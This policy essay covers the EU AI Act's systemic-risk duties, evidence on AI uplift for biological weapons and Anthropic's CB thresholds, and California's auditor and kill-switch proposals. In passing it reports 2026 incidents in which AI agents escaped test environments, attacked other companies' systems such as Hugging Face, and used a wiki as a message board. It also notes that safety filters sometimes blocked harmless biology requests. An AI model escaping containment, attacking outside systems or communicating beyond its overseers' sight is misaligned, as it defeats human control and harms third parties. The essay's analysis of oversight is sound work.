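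A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it. It can then argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, this argument has to be based on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog. For example, a company might show that an inefficiently trained model scores far below the leading ones on many benchmarks. Since low scores would help the company, the Commission needs to check that the company tried hard to get high ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification. A company whose model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months.

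### The four duties in Article 55

The provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack

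These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

Article 55 does not explain how to decide whether a risk is low enough. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the main guidance, the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, as independent experts appointed by the Commission. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission (2025) accepts it as a way to comply, and companies that do not follow it must show compliance in other ways.

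| Step | The company's judgment | What the Commission can contest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify risks | Which risks to add to the four that the Code names | The omission of a serious risk |
| Model them | How the harm could happen and how likely each stage is | Scenarios or estimates without a sound basis |
| Evaluate | Which tests to run, and how hard to push the model | Methods below the state of the art |
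| Compare with risk tiers | Where the tiers lie and how large a safety margin to leave | Tiers that are unsuitable or impossible to measure |
| Decide | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | A release that raises serious, substantiated concern about systemic risk |
| Report | How to present the evidence and what to leave out of the public summary | A late, incomplete or misleading report |

The Commission can therefore contest every step, but it does not approve models before release.

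Every company that signs the Code must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last risk is about manipulating large populations or people who make important decisions, so a chatbot's conversation with one suicidal user does not fit it well.

The company models a risk by tracing how the AI model could lead to harm. Criminals attacking a hospital might need to steal a password, move through the network and disable critical systems. If their chances at these three stages are 50%, 40% and 20%, each given success at the stage before, the attack has a 4% chance of success. An AI model that raised only their chance at the last stage, to 60%, would triple the overall chance to 12%. Evaluators can then concentrate on the stage where the AI model makes the most difference.

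A risk tier is much like a capability threshold. For each risk, the company must normally define tiers by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be above what the current model can do. Before release, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the company compares the model with its tiers, takes its safeguards into account and leaves a safety margin. The margin allows for abilities that the tests may have missed and for users who may get around the safeguards.

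The company then decides whether to go ahead with development, release or use. If the risk is unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access. The company sends the AI Office a detailed Model Report by the time it releases the model, and publishes a summary if that would help others assess or reduce the risks.

### Outside evaluators

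The Code also requires signatories to have independent, qualified outsiders evaluate each model, in addition to the company's own tests. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* connects this rule to longstanding concerns about companies' own evaluations.

The rule has two exceptions, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the Code's process, judged partly by similar benchmark scores. This exception resembles the 510(k) route for medical devices and is just as poorly suited to a more capable successor. A company can also skip the evaluation if it looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any, but it must then treat its own results as more uncertain.

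The company chooses the evaluators, who may hesitate to upset a customer. The AI Office can check some of their work by running its own tests.

### Deadlines after a death

A company that follows the Code must send the AI Office a first report as soon as it establishes or reasonably suspects that its model contributed to a death, and no later than 10 days after learning of the model's involvement. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. These three limits match the rules for high-risk systems, and the Code adds a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

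This reporting duty partly makes up for the fact that most companion chatbots are not classed as high-risk. If a company's chatbot runs on its own systemic-risk model and contributes to a suicide, the company probably has to report the death under Article 55. A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model does not have this duty, and the model's developer may never hear about the death.

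### An imaginary model that fails its tests

For example, a company that has signed the Code might be training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. Its framework, the document that sets out its safety procedure, includes a tier for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it can disable a simulated hospital network without human help in at least half of its attempts. To allow for chance, the company treats the tier as reached if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate is above 50%.

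The model succeeds in 15 of 40 attempts, or 37.5%. The confidence interval runs from about 24% to 53%, so the company treats the tier as reached. An outside evaluator with better tools then gets 22 successes in 40 attempts, which suggests that the company's tests understated the danger.

Under its framework, the company could still release the model if its safeguards stopped at least 95% of attempts to get help with such an attack, but testers get past them 12 times in 100. The company decides that the risk is unacceptable and delays the release by two months. It improves the safeguards, protects the model better against theft and repeats the tests. It will release the model only if the new safeguards meet the 95% requirement.

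The company chose every number in this procedure. If it had set the tier at 80%, neither set of results would have reached that level, and the release could have gone ahead on time with the weaker safeguards. The AI Office could object that an 80% tier was too lenient, but unless it asked for the results earlier, it might not see them until the company submitted its Model Report at release.

METR (2025) has published a sample framework that companies can adapt. It has sections on tiers, deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and estimating when future models will reach higher tiers.

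### Who signed

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and several smaller companies had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the signatories.

A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice still has to meet the Article 55 duties. But the Commission has to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, and signatories have a clearer idea of what the AI Office expects.

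### The Commission's powers and possible fines

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that a structured dialogue usually comes before such an order. The Commission can make any commitments the company offers in that dialogue binding.

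Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, far above the maximum penalties in the US state laws. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, which should make it harder to hide a bad test result.

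The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers were about to take effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Office can also get help from outside experts under procedures that came into force on 10 August 2026 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

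### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release.

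In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about AI agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. It would not say when it received the report. The date matters because Article 55 prohibits undue delay in reporting, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the agents weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident. A few days later, Cornelißen reports, a Commission spokesman said the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. By then, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

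OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November the AI Office asked for more, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since.

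The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, citing Bloomberg). It has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It does not appear to have fined a provider or restricted a model under these powers.

The incidents happened during testing, so an investigation would have to settle whether the Act covers them. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in October doubted that it applied. But Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack had already been released. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to act on a dangerous model until its developer puts it on the market.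 Following the Code's rules on development would then be largely voluntary.

### Who should set the tiers?

Companies have a financial interest in setting risk tiers that their models won't reach. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often measure them with tests that outsiders can't check. The paper compares how three companies' main published safety policies treat cyberattacks. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm it could cause, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no threshold for cyberattacks. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "high" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. The paper warns that one company's weak threshold puts pressure on the others to match it.

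Groups including The Future Society made a related criticism in an open letter that Uuk describes. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and urged the EU to develop the ability to check claims about computation and test results.

The usual objection to fixed numbers, as in the debate over the US state laws, is that the technology changes too fast. The compute threshold supports this objection, because the Commission must update it when necessary and can do so without new legislation, yet it was still 10^25 in July 2026. An outdated tier could do more damage than an outdated compute threshold, because a tier could let a dangerous model through or hold back a harmless one, while the threshold only determines who must assess their models. The evidence needed to set a number may also be missing. Even Anterola and colleagues, who want common minimums,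 found too little to set one for biological risks.

This is a good argument against writing pass marks into the Act, but it does not show that companies should make the final decision. The AI Office sees many developers' frameworks, so it could ask a company to justify a tier that is much more lenient than its competitors'. It could also publish examples of tiers it considers too weak, and revise the examples every year as models and tests change. Companies would then have less to gain from a lenient tier, and they could still propose a better test when an old one stopped being useful.

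## Biological weapons: from a capability test to a legal finding

A developer that sets a risk tier for biological weapons can test a model for that risk by asking it questions, having specialists probe it, running planning exercises, or watching novices work in a laboratory with and without AI. The methods that most closely resemble a real attack are the slowest and most expensive.

### Four kinds of evidence

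Knowledge questions are the cheapest capability test to run. The widely used Virology Capabilities Test consists of multiple-choice questions that include images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 0.58, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. (Mythos is the version of Anthropic's top model for vetted customers, and Fable is the same model with stricter safeguards for everyone else.) A high score shows that the model knows a lot about virology, but a novice may not know what to ask it or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

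Developers can also have a model plan a long task by itself and use software to grade the plan. This is quick, but the grades may be a poor measure of the model's ability. Anthropic intends to drop one of its automated biology tests because it doubts that a high-scoring design would work.

In expert red-teaming, specialists in biological and chemical defence try to get dangerous help from the model. They often use a version without the usual safety training, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. Anthropic's specialists rate the help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could provide. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0, so with this few raters, the result can depend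 on who is chosen.

A planning exercise tests a team using AI rather than the model alone. Anthropic and a partner paired five biologists, two of them specialists in plant disease, with people skilled at using AI. Each team had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an imaginary engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. These results suggest that AI can replace some scarce expertise, although five teams are a very small sample and nobody had to carry out a plan.

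### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Practical skill is hard to test on paper, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had access only to the internet.

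The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had safety training and a short course on using AI, but no biology teaching. Their five tasks resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The models ran without their usual safety filters. The assessors did not know which group had done the work they were assessing.

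The main outcome was how many people in each group completed all three core tasks. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | about 0.97 to 1.60 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 1.28 | about 1.02 to 1.60 |
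| All three core tasks, statistical model | – | – | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, statistical model | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

A standard approximation from the numbers of participants gives the two intervals for growing cells. The others come from Hong and colleagues.

The groups did not differ significantly on the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but when everyone was included, the differences could have been due to chance. Its members also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

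The last two rows of the table come from an analysis that combined all five tasks. It puts the chance that AI helps with a typical task at about 86%. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance. The result for regular attenders also needs some caution, because excluding people who dropped out can undo the balance that random assignment created.

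Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. The group with access to AI considered it less useful in the eighth week than in the second.

### Why the trial does not rule out uplift

Only nine people finished the core tasks. If three more members of the AI group had done so, the ratio would have been about 1.4 instead of 0.79. The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 means the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

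Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. The researchers calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The trial provides some evidence against a very large effect. If mid-2025 models had made novices five times as likely to finish, the AI group would probably have had around 25 successes instead of four. This is useful because some of the public debate had assumed that a model with expert knowledge would turn its users into experts. But a modest increase could still matter if many people tried to make a weapon.

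It is also unclear how well the trial represents a real attempt. The participants' work was easier because they did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. But they could use AI only during sessions, and a determined group might have more time, more training and better tools.

### More capable models since 2025

The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which several newer generations have since replaced. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it judged that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

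*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from later planning exercises in Anthropic's own assessment, which show further progress. Graders estimated that teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their plans without it. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants in the two Mythos 5.2 scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which details mattered.

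These exercises produced plans, so they don't show whether a novice with a late-2026 model would do better in the laboratory. Manual skill may still be a problem, but wrong answers about DNA, which held back many participants in 2025, may be less common now. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### How Anthropic turns the evidence into a decision

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

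CB-1 triggers several protections. Software checks conversations as they happen and blocks dangerous ones, with exemptions only for approved users. Anthropic also pays people to find ways around its safeguards, prepares to respond quickly when someone does, and protects the model against theft. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model has crossed CB-1, but it applies the protections anyway. It made a similar choice in 2025, when it described stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as "a precautionary decision". Opus 4 was one of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, which found no significant difference. That result doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, because the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

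The consequences of crossing CB-2 are less clear. Anthropic's summary of findings on Mythos 5.1 lists no additional step that crossing the threshold would require. Anthropic had already restricted biology research with both peaceful and military uses on Mythos 5 and 5.1, although it judged both models to be below CB-2. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that many decisions fall between the two thresholds, and proposes adding warning levels there based on which obstacles a model removes.

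In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what result would have led to the opposite decision. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* argues that such decisions now depend largely on informal judgment, because models keep getting top marks on the formal tests. Anthropic can also change the threshold itself. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists a revised threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report.

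Anthropic made all these judgments itself. Outside specialists took part in the red-teaming but did not decide whether the model had crossed a threshold. Before release, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5's ability to speed up AI research but did not check compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model was probably below CB-2, but criticises how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The decision relied heavily on a small group of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the biological and chemical risks. The review estimates that the human competitors in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the comparison may have understated the model's ability. It recommends letting an outside assessor see the unpublished data and publish a conclusion.

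### "Expert-level assistance"

Anthropic sets its own thresholds, but a court would have to apply the words of a statute. California's SB 53 treats a model's "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon as a possible source of catastrophic risk, but does not define the phrase.

The phrase could describe the quality of the help, in which case knowledge tests and red-teaming are the most relevant evidence. They support different conclusions. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the experts' average on virology questions, but those questions were not about making a weapon. In the red-teaming, which was about making a weapon, the biologists' median rating was 2, one level below what Anthropic's scale calls "expert-level".

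The phrase could also mean help as useful to the user as a human expert's. On that reading, Hong and colleagues' trial is strong evidence that mid-2025 models fell short, because a biologist helping each participant in person for eight weeks would presumably have got more than 5% of them through the core tasks.

The first reading seems closer to the law's wording, which refers to the assistance a model provides, not to whether the user succeeds. On that reading, a regulator could reasonably argue that late-2026 models without safeguards meet the description, at least for some parts of the work. It would still have to account for expert ratings of the same model that ranged from useless to very good.

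### "Foreseeable and material risk"

Foreseeability is the easiest part to establish. A company that sets thresholds for biological weapons and builds filters to prevent its models from helping with them can hardly argue that it did not foresee the danger.

Whether the risk is "material" depends on its size, and a trial supplies only one of the numbers needed to estimate that. Suppose 20 groups a year try to carry out a biological attack and, without AI, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing more than 50 people. There would then be one such attack every 50 years on average. If AI multiplied each group's chance by 1.42, there would be one extra attack about every 120 years. At 2.62, the upper end of the interval, there would be one extra attack about every 31 years. At the lower end, AI would slightly reduce the number of such attacks.

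If 200 groups tried instead of 20, each of these effects would be ten times as large. Nobody knows the number of groups or their chance of success, and a better trial would not measure either. Jackson and colleagues explain that engineers developed this kind of calculation for systems such as nuclear reactors, whose possible failures they could largely specify in advance. For AI, many of the numbers must come from experts, who struggle to give well-calibrated estimates.

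The calculation also has to include safeguards. Red-teamers often test a model without them, but most of the public can use only the protected version, so the risk from releasing it depends on how often someone gets around the filters or steals the model. Anthropic considers the catastrophic risk from known types of weapon "low, but still not negligible" when the model's protections are in place. A court could find that even a low risk is material when the harm is mass death, but SB 53 sets no threshold below which a risk is immaterial.

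### A material contribution to deaths

SB 53 also requires that the model would "materially contribute" to the deaths or injuries. Before an attack, this is a prediction that evidence of uplift supports. After an attack, investigators would have to decide whether the model made a difference in that case.

A trial can help a little. If AI multiplies the success rate by *R*, the share of successful AI users who would have failed without it is roughly:

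share = (*R* − 1) / *R*

When *R* is 1.42, the share is about 30%, so a successful attacker would more likely than not have succeeded anyway. The share passes 50% only when *R* is above 2. Some US courts have used this reasoning in lawsuits over drugs and toxic chemicals, looking for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk. Hong and colleagues' interval includes values above and below 2, so their trial could not settle whether *R* passes that threshold. "Materially contribute" may also be a weaker requirement, which a model could meet by saving an attacker months of work.

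Records of the attacker's conversations with the model would be much better evidence than the average result of an experiment with students. They could show that the attacker was stuck on a problem, that the model solved it, and that the attacker used the solution. But investigators might not find such records if the attacker ran a downloaded model on a private computer.

It would be easier to show that a company had broken its own framework, as the Midas Project alleged of OpenAI. Anthropic has put CB-1 and CB-2 in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Releasing a CB-1 model without the promised protections could therefore violate SB 53. CB-2 would be much harder to enforce, because it has no test score that a court could compare with the company's decision.

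### Whether to act before there is proof

A conclusive trial would take a long time. It would need roughly 630 participants, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 12%. They published their results almost six months after the last session. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months in 2026, so the results of a larger trial would probably describe a model that few people still used. The larger trial would also have to use harmless materials, so someone could still argue that a real weapon is different, and complete proof might come only from an attack.

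There is already some sign of interest from people with more skill than the trial's participants. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This does not establish that they were building a weapon, but it suggests that trials should include trained scientists, who may need only a little help.

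Restricting models on weak evidence also does harm, because much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines and treatments. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Two months later, it cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such mistakes, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company still barred work with possible harmful uses in subjects including virology and toxicology.

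Outsiders can partly measure how often models fail to answer harmless biology questions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, that the organisation now regularly gives to many companies' models. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Some of these prompts deliberately resemble dangerous ones, so the model probably answers a larger share of ordinary biology questions.

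Vetting users can reduce the burden that restrictions place on legitimate research. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version. A university or drug company can probably do this more easily than a student or a small laboratory in a poor country. Vetting might not have stopped the scientists Anthropic blocked, since a dangerous user can have good credentials.

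The case for acting early is strongest when the restriction is easy to undo. Anthropic tightened its filters on limited evidence and relaxed them within two months. The tighter filters hindered researchers somewhat but probably did no lasting damage. A statute that barred AI from helping with virology would be much harder to correct. Legislators could let expert ratings or planning exercises trigger temporary safeguards, which would lapse unless the developer or a regulator renewed them on newer evidence. They could require stronger evidence, such as a laboratory trial with a clear result, before a regulator keeps a model off the market indefinitely.

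## Independent auditors and emergency shutdown powers

Anthropic decides for itself whether its models have crossed its thresholds for biological weapons, and California's SB 53 lets other developers do the same. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set rules for outside auditors who could check such decisions, but neither law requires a company to hire one. By December, state legislators were proposing to put evaluators inside the companies and to let officials suspend a dangerous model.

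### Designated verification organizations

Under SB 813, California can designate auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs) if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing how to measure them. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and the criteria.

A group of biosecurity specialists, for example, might apply to assess whether models help people make weapons. It would have to submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it planned to use. The agency would consider whether the group had enough technical experts, managed its conflicts of interest and was free from the control of the companies it assessed. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for reasons that include misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.

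The law does not specify any test or pass mark. Working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, will help the agency identify standards. Until the groups agree on standards, two IVOs could measure the same danger differently and reach different conclusions. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, funding and governance, but does not have to report what it found. Legislators could therefore learn how an IVO tests whether models help with weapons without learning which models did.

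The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the bill a "voluntary flexible framework". A company can develop and sell AI in California without dealing with an IVO.

### The auditor registry

AB 1405 covers a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the text, the state must open an online registry by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. The child-safety audits of companion chatbots that California now requires are probably covered. A laboratory that a developer hires voluntarily to test a model's knowledge of virology probably does not have to register.

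An auditor that registers must list the laws it works under, describe the standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims about its accuracy. It does not have to pass an exam, and the registry will carry a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors listed.

After each audit, the auditor must give the company a signed report that includes:

- the results and the evidence for them
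- any faults and, where appropriate, ways to fix them
- whether the company followed its own safety rules
- anything the auditor could not examine, including material gaps in its access

The auditor must keep its records for 10 years, but AB 1405 does not require it to publish the report or send it to the state. A company could therefore keep a damning report secret. The state's main power is over the auditor, which it can remove from the registry for breaking the rules and refer to the Attorney General.

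### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The first audits are due in 2028, a year before California's registry has to open.

An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own safety framework can determine whether it ran the tests it promised and acted on the results. The auditor will learn much less if the framework is vague.

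### Why California went further

In the summer of 2026, some AI agents escaped from test environments that were supposed to be closed off. *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026) describes several incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens" of escapes. The best known, the July attack on Hugging Face, hurt nobody, and SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report it.

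On 18 September Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law within two months. According to Kuang, Newsom wanted proposals for outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of the companies' safety frameworks, wider incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". Some of these ideas came from SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024. He also told agencies to fast-track SB 813 and AB 1405, so their criteria and registry may be ready before the legal deadlines.

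The agencies' report came out on 18 November, with advice from four outside experts. It recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI developers, and that independent testers check models during training, development and use. Developers would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

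The proposal for state standards would change the law most. Under SB 53, a developer can comply with a weak safety plan as long as it describes the plan honestly. If the state set minimum standards, an auditor could find the plan itself unlawful. The report has no legal force, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January.

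### The ASSURE Act (AB 1)

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December. The bill's terms could change before any vote. The table compares it with SB 53, which it would amend. Most of the details come from her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), and the new compute threshold comes from *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill.

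| | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 (proposed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
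| Outside evaluators | The developer describes how it uses them | The state assigns them to large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | The state could suspend training, use or release |

The new definition of a large developer would cover well-funded start-ups with little revenue, which SB 53 mostly exempts. The lower compute threshold matches the EU's.

State-assigned evaluators would work inside the large developers. They could see a worrying test result soon after it appears and ask why the company had dropped a test or changed a threshold, whereas an auditor who visits once a year mostly learns about decisions already made. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. It limits how long they stay at one plant so that they do not become too close to the people they inspect, and AI evaluators would need a similar rule.

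AB 1 would also require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, not only before releasing it. A company's staff may use a powerful model for months before the public can. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that developers would have to "address" severe dangers as well as assess them, which sounds closer to the duty in SB 1047 than to the disclosure rules that replaced it.

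An assessment before internal use might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, though, because the agents escaped during a cybersecurity test. Testing a model for dangerous abilities means letting it try to use them, so the law would also have to regulate the test environment. For example, it could require an independent check, before a test begins, that the agents cannot reach the internet.

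The bill's wider reporting duty is easier to justify. Bauer-Kahan's office points out that much of what the public knows about the summer's incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports. With a 24-hour deadline, the state could act while an incident was still going on.

### Limits on AI research (SB 27)

State Senator Josh Becker introduced a second proposal, SB 27, on the same day. According to Newsweek, developers would have to publish independently verified monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers. The California Office of Emergency Services could limit computing power for frontier research, set a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay the use of new models to automate AI research.

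A limit on the share of computing power used for research would do little to slow a growing company. Under a 40% limit, a company with 100,000 chips could use 40,000 for research, and 80,000 if it doubled its total. Companies would also have a reason to relabel their work, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Mowshowitz mentions an OpenAI employee who likes AB 1 but worries about limits of this kind. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 despite the risk of poor implementation, because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

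### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluators as people who audit systems on behalf of the companies that make them. Evaluators have a reason to be lenient, because a company can hire someone else next year. SB 813 allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rule prevents bonuses for favorable reports, but a company can still replace an IVO whose report it dislikes.

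There is good evidence from pollution control that auditors' independence matters. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, economists led by Esther Duflo studied auditors who measured factory pollution. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

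The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of payment mattered by itself. It also involved a quantity that a second inspector could remeasure, while a judgment about whether a model gives "expert-level" help is harder to check. Still, the experiment supports AB 1's approach of having the state assign evaluators, even if companies covered the cost through a fee.

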